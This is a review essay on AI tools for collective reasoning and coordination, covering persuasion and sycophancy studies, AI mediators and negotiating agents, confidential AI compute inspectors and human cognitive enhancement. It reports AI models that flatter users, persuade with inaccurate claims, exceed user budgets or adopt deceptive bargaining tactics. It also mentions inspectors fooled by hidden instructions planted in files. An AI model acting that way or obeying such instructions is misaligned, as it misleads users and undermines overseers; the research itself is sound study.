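Training a model to persuade does not necessarily make it honest. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. The most persuasive approach was to pack the conversation with factual claims.

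The researchers checked over 466,000 of those claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. One possible reason is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones. The experiments show that how far a conversation shifts people's views is a poor measure of how well it informs them. A company that tuned an assistant to persuade a sceptical board could therefore leave the board worse informed without intending to deceive it. The experiments don't show that false claims persuade better than true ones, or that people ended up with worse political views, since most of these issues have no agreed right answer.

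### Advice that agrees

A sycophantic assistant can do harm by making a person more confident in a view they already hold. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

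Some of these participants may have been in the right, but an adviser that would have agreed with them either way gave them no reason to become more certain.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in politics. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the challenging ones as highly biased. This could make a tool that corrects beliefs hard to sell. A manager who wants to launch on time can choose an assistant that approves of the plan, and may sincerely believe it is neutral.

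### Biases that grow between people and AI

Even an AI that isn't trying to please anyone can have its own biases, often learned from people. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* found an acquiescence bias in models' forecasts, a tendency to favour "yes" that people also have. The three models in Spiro's study overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Models can also exaggerate a human bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how models and people responded to the same dilemmas. The models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did, even when action would have done more good. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. An overseer who asked "should we delay the launch?" might get different advice from one who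 asked "should we go ahead?"

Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed how such a bias can pass back to people, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Their experiment worked like this:

1. People looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. They answered "sad" about 53% of the time, a slight bias.
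2. The researchers trained an image classifier on those answers. It answered "sad" about 65% of the time.
3. New participants judged the faces, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Over time, their first answers also shifted towards "sad", from about 50% to about 56%.

The second step follows from how such models learn. If people label 53% of a set of hard-to-judge pictures "sad", and the model can't otherwise tell them apart, its most accurate prediction is "sad" for every one. This matches 53% of the training labels, but makes the model far more biased than the people who labelled the pictures.

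In the third step, people gave their first answer on each picture before they saw the AI's, so they must have absorbed its bias from earlier pictures. The effect was much weaker when people interacted with other people. But accurate AI systems made people's judgements more accurate, so this influence can also be useful.

Judging faces for a moment is very different from assessing an AI model's risk over several weeks. Spiro looked for such an effect outside the laboratory, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but mostly as expected if both were approaching the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so its result doesn't rule one out. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually good at forecasting, and were considerably more accurate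 than those three models. An organisation that trains its risk-assessment AI on its own reviewers' ratings, then shows those reviewers the AI's ratings, would have every part of the feedback loop in place.

### Tools for better reasoning

Several writers have proposed AI tools to improve reasoning. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt et al., 2026) suggests tools that track how reliable a source has been, highlight manipulative rhetoric, produce forecasts automatically, and help people act on their long-term values. These are designs, and the strength of the evidence varies a lot between kinds of tool.

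| Proposal | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Automated forecasting | The AI is accurate on ordinary questions. It improved people's forecasts in one large trial, with an older model. |
| The strongest arguments on both sides | Debates helped judges whose alternative was an adviser that was wrong half the time. They made little difference when the AI was usually right. |
| An assistant that asks questions but gives no answers | Ming tried one with 30 people. Those inclined to copy answers did no better than people without AI, and users disliked it. |
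| Public track records | Several exist for forecasting. They measure the adviser's accuracy, not whether readers' beliefs improve. |
| Personal advisers that share reliable methods | A proposal, with no trial. |

Persuasive advice can feel the same as accurate advice, and public track records help people distinguish them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets forecasts and reasons from three AI companies beside those of experts and the Metaculus community, so anyone can later check who was right. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* proposes an open dashboard showing which forecasters, human or AI, are most accurate on questions that public and private decision-makers choose. Good Judgment has a stake in the results because it sells human forecasts, but a fair contest would test those forecasts too.

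A forecasting record needs many questions to be useful. If an adviser gives an 80% chance to events that happen 70% of the time, it would take about 84 such events for the gap to be twice the usual sampling error. An adviser could build that record within months on elections and share prices, but not on serious AI accidents. Forecasting elections and share prices well doesn't guarantee forecasting AI accidents well.

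In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes for a world in which everyone has a trustworthy AI adviser and the advisers use shared, reliable methods. If uncontrolled self-improvement by AI was dangerous, the advisers would warn people, and each person would know that others were getting the same warning. Goldhaber lists several objections, including sycophancy, the difficulty of confirming that advice is wise, and AI companies' incentive to play down catastrophic risk. Advisers that use the same methods could also make the same mistakes.

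People also lose something when they leave forecasting to AI. Harford argues that making a forecast is often as valuable as the forecast itself, because it makes experts and decision-makers think carefully about what could happen. He cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A hospital board could get some of this benefit if, before anyone saw the AI's estimate, each member wrote down the probability that the dose checker has a serious fault and what would change that probability. The board could then score the members' and the AI's estimates against what happened, and would learn over time whether members who think they forecast better than the AI actually do.

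## AI assistance for negotiation and agreement

Suppose accurate forecasts convinced two rival AI companies that racing endangered them both. They would still have to agree on what each would give up, and each would have to believe the other would comply. Such an agreement can fail at four steps, and researchers have proposed a different kind of AI help for each.

| Step | How it could fail between the companies | Proposed help from AI | Evidence so far |
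| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a deal that all prefer | Neither notices that a shared testing schedule would suit both | Drafts proposals from each side's views, or bargains for each side | Several experiments with people |
| Trusting what others say | Each exaggerates how much a delay would cost it | Hears both sides in confidence and suggests terms | One experiment, on selling a web address |
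| Checking that they comply | One trains a larger model in secret | Reads confidential records and reports only whether the company kept the rule | Early prototypes, and hardware that is mostly unbuilt |
| Making promises bind | One starts racing as soon as it pays to | Settles disputes and applies penalties | Designs only |

Leading AI developers already say they would prefer a joint slowdown, so their main difficulties are probably those in the last two rows, which have the least evidence.

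### Drafting a statement that a group can accept

The best-tested of these tools is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tried it with 5,734 people in the UK, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It works like this:

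1. About five people each write a short paragraph in private, giving their opinion and their reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A reward model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The machine combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. The group members rank these drafts themselves, then each writes a private criticism of the winner.
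6. The machine writes new drafts that take the criticisms into account, and the group votes again.

The voting rule affects which statement wins. Suppose three of the five rate statement A at 7 out of 7 and statement B at 5, while the other two rate A at 1 and B at 5. A wins by three votes to two, although B has the higher average (5 against 4.6) and nobody dislikes it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up by the machine's developers, explains that averaging the ratings might let people gain influence by exaggerating. It adds that a designer could choose a rule that gives minorities more weight.

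In the experiments, the machine's statements reflected minority opinions at least in proportion to the number of people who held them. Those people made up 29% of a group on average, and an analysis of the texts estimated the weight of their opinions at 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. The machine's bigger advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds.

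Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and one split four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. The benefit may come from mediation in general, since views seemed to converge about as much when a group preferred the human mediator's statement.

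The machine doesn't check facts, though, so five people who share a mistaken belief may agree on a well-written version of it. The participants also had nothing to lose by agreeing, unlike a company that endorses a slowdown.

In *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) suggest that people may trust the machine because it seems objective, without understanding design choices such as how it ranks statements. Participants in the main experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements, so researchers could test this by telling some groups that a person had written them. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández examines the idea of democracy built into the machine. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the argument, the machine's goal, training data and voting rule all reflect a particular view of what deliberation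 is for. The example of statements A and B supports this, since a different voting rule would have picked a different winner. The 2026 paper also describes Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with the free discussion Habermas had in mind.

It is also unclear how well the method would work for large groups. The developers think it could handle hundreds of people, but they tested it on groups of up to five. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had ordinary language models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and every model covered minority opinions less well than other opinions. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and its solution is to have AI representatives deliberate for them.

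### Telling a mediator what you won't tell the other side

Negotiators often hide what they want from a deal. A buyer who needs a web address in time for a product launch won't mention the deadline, because the seller could hold out for more money. Once the two agree on a price, the buyer can safely reveal the deadline, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, used this idea in an experiment with 344 people, who negotiated in pairs over a fictional web address. In some pairs, after the two sides agreed on a deal, an AI mediator interviewed each in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). People in these pairs rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.6 out of 7 on average, versus 4.9 in pairs without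 a mediator. The mediator almost never changed the price, but it added terms such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer.

The acceptance rate suggests that people thought the new deals were at least as good, but it doesn't show how much they gained. The pairs without a mediator had no comparable interview, so the extra attention could explain some of the difference in satisfaction. Still, the result is much better than that of an older system Yang and Nyarko describe, in which pairs had to reopen the negotiation themselves and only 21 of the 163 pairs with a deal that could be improved did improve it.

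The method relies on the parties settling the most contested term before anyone reveals a secret. Two AI companies could use it to arrange the details of a slowdown, such as when inspectors visit. It would help less in deciding how long each company waits, because that is the most contested term.

Companies may also lie to the mediator. Suppose company A would pay up to $10 million for company B's safety-testing software, and B would sell it for $6 million or more. The mediator hears both figures in confidence and proposes the midpoint, $8 million. If A claims its limit is $7 million, the price falls to $6.5 million. But if B also claims to need at least $9 million, the mediator finds no overlap, and the companies miss a deal that both wanted. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could handle rapid AI progress, notes in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination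 tech* that this problem has no complete solution. According to known impossibility theorems, a mediator that never rewarded lying would have to give up many good deals. Forethought hopes instead for mediators that make lying rarely worthwhile, or that make it hard for companies to know when lying would help them.

### Agents that bargain for people

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so a trade could benefit both sides. Every participant played three games. In one the AI suggested trades, in another it commented on the player's own ideas, and in the third it could trade for the player. Participants most often preferred the AI that suggested trades (44%, against 19% for the one that could trade for them), but groups earned significantly more in total only when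 they could use the AI that traded for them. The AI's proposals were better than people's own in all three games, but people often changed or ignored its advice.

Players without a trading agent also benefited, earning 21.6% more because the agents offered them better trades.

Haggling over a price is different because one side's gain is the other's loss. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine AI models bargained with each other over cars, electronics and property, and the stronger models got better prices both as buyers and as sellers. Some agents also exceeded their user's budget or sold at a loss. These models are now old, but a later experiment with real goods found a similar advantage for stronger models.

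In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran two simulated versions of the market in which each employee had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet employees rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06, on a scale where 4 favours neither side). Of the 28 employees who had each model once, 11 preferred the weaker model's deals.

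So a stronger agent takes from a weaker one when they are dividing a fixed amount, but can benefit everyone when a trade creates value. An agreement to slow AI development would involve both situations. Every company would gain from a lower risk of disaster, but the companies would also have to decide who waits longer. The company with the best model would presumably have the best negotiator, and its rivals might not notice that they had accepted worse terms. That seems a good reason for the companies to use a neutral mediator, or at least to all negotiate with the same model.

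Telling an agent to be tough may not help much. In a large competition between AI negotiators, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that dominant agents got a larger share of the deals they made, but did not reach agreement more often or create more value. Warmth was an important factor in success. An agent may also adopt tactics its user never asked for. Examples in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) include overstating one's needs and building trust in order to betray it when the stakes are highest.

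### An inspector that keeps secrets

Suppose companies A and B have agreed that for the next 90 days neither will use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. B wants proof that A is complying, but A won't show its code to a rival. Forethought proposes that they jointly hire an AI auditor and agree in advance on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads A's records and requests anything that seems to be missing. It then gives both companies its answers, tells them how good it thinks its access was, and deletes A's data. B would go through the same process.

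The companies need to fix the questions in advance because every answer reveals some information. If B could keep asking whether A's training run was above a size of B's choosing, ten answers would narrow the size to about a thousandth of the original range.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's task into checking the computing that a company declares and checking that there is none it hasn't declared. Suppose A has 200,000 chips and declares a training run on 20,000 of them. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run will use about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which is within the limit. But A could break the limit by secretly adding about 12,000 chips, or 7% of those it says are doing other work. The inspector would therefore need to see:

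- the code, data and logs of the declared run, parts of which it could repeat to check that they really produce the declared model
- what the other 180,000 chips were doing, to within a few per cent, based on measurements such as power use and the data passing between chips
- signs of chips that A hasn't declared, which would have to come from outside A's own records, for example from whistleblowers or satellite images.

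B has to trust that the inspector saw everything relevant and wasn't influenced by A. A has to trust that the inspector won't pass on secrets. Secure hardware could help with both. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read, and it can provide cryptographic proof of which program it ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose using one to run safety tests on a secret model when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. Both companies would still have to trust the chipmaker, which would be much harder for the United States and China.

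The inspection could go wrong in several ways.

| Problem | Possible safeguard |
| --- | --- |
| A invents records of work for customers | Compare the records with sensors that A doesn't control |
| A trains in a hidden data centre | Protect and reward whistleblowers, interview staff, use national intelligence |
| A's files contain hidden instructions telling the inspector to approve | Test the inspector on files with planted instructions |
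| A or B trained the model that the inspector uses, and it favours its developer | Use models from several sources and compare their reports |
| A finds a way to get a more capable model from the same number of operations | None from inspection, because A has kept the rule |

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) presents a prototype AI auditor for private files that partly addresses the problem of hidden instructions. The prototype takes a digital fingerprint of the files before the audit starts, so a company can't add instructions in response to the auditor's questions, though it could still plant some beforehand.

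The last problem in the table is with the rule itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that better algorithms let developers do more and more with small amounts of computing, and that developers can combine several small groups of chips for one large run. Companies would therefore have to keep revising the limit, and might have to negotiate each revision.

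False alarms could also destroy an agreement. If an inspector checks both companies every month and has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a violation in each check, there is about a 71% chance of at least one false accusation within a year. A reported violation should therefore lead to a closer investigation before anyone abandons the deal.

Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. They describe six largely independent kinds of check: security features built into chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified, but expect that companies or states could evade the three hardware-based checks until much more research is done. The other three need little new technology. How well they work depends on how many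 people have to know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### Tools for rivals, and for cartels

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues for building negotiation and verification tools early. When AI is improving quickly, starting a few months sooner could mean a tool is ready before the danger it is meant to address. One group can also start building a tool alone, while delaying a dangerous technology may require many parties to agree.

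This argument is stronger for inspection than for negotiation. Forethought itself expects businesses to pay for faster negotiation and arbitration, so those tools will probably be developed without much help. Confidential inspection may need a large investment, and many of its benefits would go to people who wouldn't pay for it. Rivals would also need time to trust an inspector before relying on it in a crisis.

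Forethought worries that the same tools could help companies fix prices, criminals organise and small groups plot coups. The danger from cartels seems especially clear, because they often break down when members secretly undercut each other. An AI inspector that read every member's sales records and reported only whether each had kept to the agreed price would solve that problem. Forethought adds that small groups with a clear common interest already organise more easily than the wider public.

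An agreement between AI developers to slow down could look like a price-fixing cartel from the outside, since both are deals between rivals to hold back. One safeguard would be to publish the terms and keep only the evidence confidential, which a cartel could hardly do. Forethought thinks that speeding up the development of some AI negotiation tools would do more good than harm, but it isn't yet confident which ones.

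### Making a promise bind

A reliable inspector would be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the agreement also needs a penalty, because each side does better by racing even if its rival is certain to slow.

In Forethought's sketch of AI arbitration, the parties could put money into an account, and an AI arbitrator would pay it out if one of them broke the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma between AI companies described earlier, racing alone was worth 2 units more than slowing down together. If the inspector catches a violation with probability *d*, a company that races loses *d* times its deposit on average, so racing is worse than slowing down together once the deposit exceeds 2/*d*. That threshold is 4 units if the inspector catches half of all violations, and 20 if it catches one in ten. Better inspection reduces the deposit an agreement needs, but even with perfect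 inspection, the deposit would have to exceed 2 units.

Someone also has to be able to take the money from a company that objects, which a court could do if it recognised the arbitrator's ruling. But Forethought says that current AI systems can't handle conflicting evidence about real-world events or meet the standard of verifiable neutrality that the full version would need.

No court could reliably collect penalties from the United States or China, but Forethought suggests that sufficiently robust AI systems might one day enforce parts of a treaty. Whoever controlled such a system would have great power. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Forethought also warns that tools for making commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats, or permanently fix some decisions before people are wise enough to make them.

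When no one can enforce an agreement not to race, the main penalty for racing is that the other side will start racing too. This penalty deters cheating only if the inspector reports it in time. If an inspection takes longer than the training run, the side that cheated will already have its model.

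## Cognitive enhancement of the overseers

All the tools described so far require people to decide whether to trust an AI. Some researchers would rather increase the overseers' own cognitive ability. More capable overseers might solve problems that today's experts cannot, or at least recognise a correct solution, without first having to trust an AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for cognitive enhancement in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think today's researchers can't tell a real method of making a superhuman AI safe from one that only looks convincing, much as alchemists couldn't tell that their recipes for gold would fail. Asking an AI for the method wouldn't help, because an AI able to find it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. Smarter people would still have ordinary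 human motives, and Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice when they were rationalising or falling for confirmation bias.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) surveys possible ways to raise human intelligence. Benson-Tilsen wants many people with IQs seven standard deviations, or 105 points, above average, a level that about one birth in a trillion would reach by chance. Benson-Tilsen rates each method numerically but says the numbers are made up.

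Greater human intelligence could also increase the risk from AI. *New Paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says a smarter humanity might be wiser about AI but might also build it sooner. More people can work in parallel on building AI than on making it safe, so extra talent could speed up development more than safety work.

### Are more intelligent people less biased?

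Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of one's own side. In an experiment by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, about 78% of American students thought the United States should ban a German car that was unusually dangerous to other drivers, but only about 51% thought Germany should ban an equally dangerous American car. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak conclude that the size of this bias has very little to do with intelligence. Stanovich thinks it depends more on how strongly someone holds the particular belief.

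In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Dan Kahan and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,111 Americans, some of whom saw results from a made-up trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse; of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. More patients got better with the cream, but the recovery rate was 75% with it and 84% without, so the cream seemed to do harm. Participants who were good with numbers were better at seeing this.

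Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively, checking the figures more carefully when their first impression is unwelcome.

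Attempts to replicate the difference between those two gaps have had mixed results. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. It is therefore doubtful that numerical ability worsens this bias, but there is little sign that it reduces it.

Intelligence does help with some other errors, such as mistakes in logic and probability, especially when people have learned the relevant rule and realise that it applies. A more able reviewer would also understand more of the hospital's four thousand lines of code. So enhancement might help overseers most where they lack understanding, and much less where they want a particular answer. Isaac Newton's intelligence did not stop him from being one of the alchemists. Yudkowsky and Soares could correctly reply that nobody has tested people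 smarter than Einstein, but that also means their hope is a guess.

### Training against bias

Training is the only form of cognitive enhancement that directly targets bias, and any overseer could start it now. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge et al., 2015) tested computer games in which players make choices, learn which biases affected them and practise avoiding them. After a single session, players' bias scores were about 32% lower immediately and still about 24% lower two or three months later. A training video on the same biases reduced scores by about 19% at both times.

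It is less certain whether such training carries over to real decisions. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave 290 graduate students one of these games either before or after an unannounced business case, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Those who had already played were less likely to choose the option that fitted their first hypothesis. But Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) reviewed the research on whether training lasts and transfers, and found only a dozen suitable articles and almost nothing on transfer. They concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that training improves real-life decisions.

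The best evidence of a lasting benefit comes from forecasting. In a four-year, government-funded tournament, Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016) found that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning made forecasts 6–11% more accurate, and the effect lasted through each year's contest. The benefit may not carry over to a board that releases one model a year, because it wouldn't get the regular scores that these forecasters did.

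Even modest gains could matter when many people decide independently. In the earlier example of ten actors, if training cut each actor's error rate by 24%, from 5% to 3.8%, the chance that at least one takes the harmful step would fall from 40% to about 32%. This assumption is generous, because training that reduces bias on a test by a quarter may not make people take the harmful step a quarter less often.

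### Drugs and brain interfaces

Drugs such as modafinil and methylphenidate change the levels of brain chemicals that affect wakefulness and attention. Doctors prescribe them for conditions such as narcolepsy and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and some healthy people take them to work better. Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled trials in healthy adults and found an average improvement of 0.12 standard deviations for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate. These would equal about two and three points on an IQ scale, although the trials tested abilities such as memory and attention rather than IQ. The effects last only as long as the drug is active.

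The drugs may make thinking worse. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people puzzles about which items to pack into a bag of limited capacity. On the drugs, people spent more time and made more moves, but their solutions were worse. An overseer who feels sharper after taking a pill may therefore be putting in more effort without making better judgments.

A brain-computer interface uses electrodes to record or stimulate nerve cells, and the measured benefits have been in patients. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the memory centres of a few people with epilepsy, using patterns recorded from the patients' own brains, and their scores on memory tests rose by roughly a third. The interfaces now in trials mostly help people with paralysis communicate or control devices, and none has made a healthy person reason better.

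Nick Bostrom expected little from brain implants in *Superintelligence*. According to *SRG 4*, a reading guide to the book, he argued that implants carry serious health risks, that eyes and ears are hard to improve on for getting information into the brain, and that the brain probably has other bottlenecks. Benson-Tilsen adds that current implants make fewer than 10,000 connections, while a major improvement in problem-solving would probably need over a million, and that electrodes kill more neurons than they record from.

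### Choosing between embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and can implant only one or two. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and add up the small effects of many genetic variants. The total, called a polygenic score, predicts a trait such as height or intelligence. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

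Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 how much this could raise intelligence. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post on their paper, reports an average gain of 11.5 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos instead of one at random. They assumed that the scores of siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 points and that the test ranks the embryos perfectly. The calculation is

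expected gain = *k* × *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the predicted scores among siblings, and *k* is how many standard deviations the best of the group typically lies above the average. For ten embryos *k* is 1.54, and 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5.

Real predictors capture only part of the genetic difference, so *s* is smaller. Nucleus Genomics, an American company that sells embryo rankings, published a new model in September 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports a projected gain of 7.2 IQ points for the best of ten embryos, which implies an *s* of about 4.7. The company's larger figure, 14.3 points, is the gap between the best and worst embryos.

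| Embryos to choose from | Gain with perfect ranking (*s* = 7.5) | Gain with Nucleus's model (*s* ≈ 4.7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.7 |

These are still projections. Nucleus tested its model on adult siblings of European ancestry, and nobody has measured the intelligence of children whose parents chose them this way. Testing on siblings is at least the right check, because differences between families don't help parents choose between their own embryos. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* found that those differences account for about half the predictive power of such scores for cognitive and educational outcomes.

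Most patients also don't have ten healthy embryos. The independent writer Gwern calculated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that the best score available in 2016 could add about 3 points with ten embryos. The estimate fell to 0.4 to 0.7 points once it included embryos lost in storage, failed implantations and miscarriages among two groups of real IVF patients. Gains rise in proportion to *s*, so the gain for the same patients might now be 1 to 1.6 points with Nucleus's model.

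Even the full 7.2 points is about half a standard deviation, and Benson-Tilsen wants seven. Shulman and Bostrom themselves expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They saw much more potential in repeating it:

1. Select the embryos with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, within six months or so.
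3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the gains have added up.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might raise IQ by as much as 65 points. Nobody has done this with human cells, and the main obstacle is making healthy sperm and eggs from stem cells for each new round. Each round would also make the final child less closely related to the parents who will raise it.

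### Editing genes

Editing would change variants directly instead of relying on chance to combine them. Benson-Tilsen calculates that a strong enough combination of editing and selection could add 50 points or more with existing polygenic scores. But these scores are based on variants that correlate with high intelligence and don't identify which ones cause it. Ralph Porneso, a genetics researcher, notes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026) that almost all of these variants lie in DNA with no known function. Editing a variant that is only near the causal one would not raise intelligence.

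Gwern notes that each edit adds little and risks damage elsewhere in the genome, and that editors could make only a few different changes at once. The measured effect on human intelligence is therefore zero. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic estimate is that editing adults' brains could raise intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations, because the edits wouldn't reach every cell and many of the relevant genes have their effect before adulthood.

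### Safety, law and fairness

Professional bodies say polygenic embryo tests shouldn't be sold yet. Porneso quotes the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which said in December 2025 that the evidence doesn't support their "predictive accuracy, safety, or clinical value". In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. It found no proof that the company could identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog can only make recommendations, and US law leaves parents largely free to buy such tests. Britain allows embryo testing only for approved serious conditions. Many countries ban heritable gene editing, and the US Congress has for years barred the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing trials of it.

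Demand for embryo screening may be stronger than the professional bodies would like. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

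Access would be uneven. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. The genetic predictions are also less accurate for people of African, Asian or mixed ancestry, because most of the data come from Europeans. If these methods ever produced much better overseers, those overseers might come mainly from a few wealthy groups and have great power over everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab, and suggest enhancing people slowly, choosing visibly altruistic people and designing their institutions carefully. But someone would have to judge who is altruistic, and children can't consent to being enhanced to become overseers.

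Selecting for test scores wouldn't select for good judgement either. In an *FAQ* on whether the technology would come too late, Benson-Tilsen says wisdom and sanity are probably even harder to increase than intelligence. The plan is to enhance so many people that some have those qualities by chance. If one person in 50 has them, finding 20 such researchers would require about 1,000 enhanced children and a way to recognise the right ones.

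### A child born in 2027

A child born in 2027 will turn 20 in 2047. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, when the child will be three. In a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, when the child would be 13.

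Benson-Tilsen agrees that genetic methods are almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI capable of improving itself and taking over the world, arrives within 15 years. But the date is uncertain. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date is around 2040, and there is a 36% chance that it still hasn't arrived in 2047. At 10% a year, that chance is 12%.

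The *FAQ* uses the same reasoning to estimate the value of starting earlier. If the annual risk of catastrophe is 5%, being ready to prevent one in 40 years instead of 50 would cut the total risk by about 5 percentage points. If the annual risk is 10%, it would cut the total by about 1 point. These figures assume that the enhanced people would certainly succeed. With a one in five chance of success, the reductions would be 1 point and 0.2 points, which might still justify the money if almost nobody else was spending any. Benson-Tilsen also doubts short AI timelines, arguing that AI mostly copies human knowledge and can't produce good new ideas. That argument is harder to defend now that AI is solving mathematical problems that most researchers didn't expect it to solve for decades.

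The stronger reply is that enhancement gives people something to do with a pause. If governments stopped AI development without a plan for making it safe, they would face the same danger when the pause ended. Getting enhanced researchers a year earlier would be worth as much as extending the pause by a year. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and say that enhancement can't run alongside AI development because the researchers would need years or decades to work on the problem. The pause would therefore have to last more than 20 years, but the longest delay any leading developer has announced is a matter of weeks.

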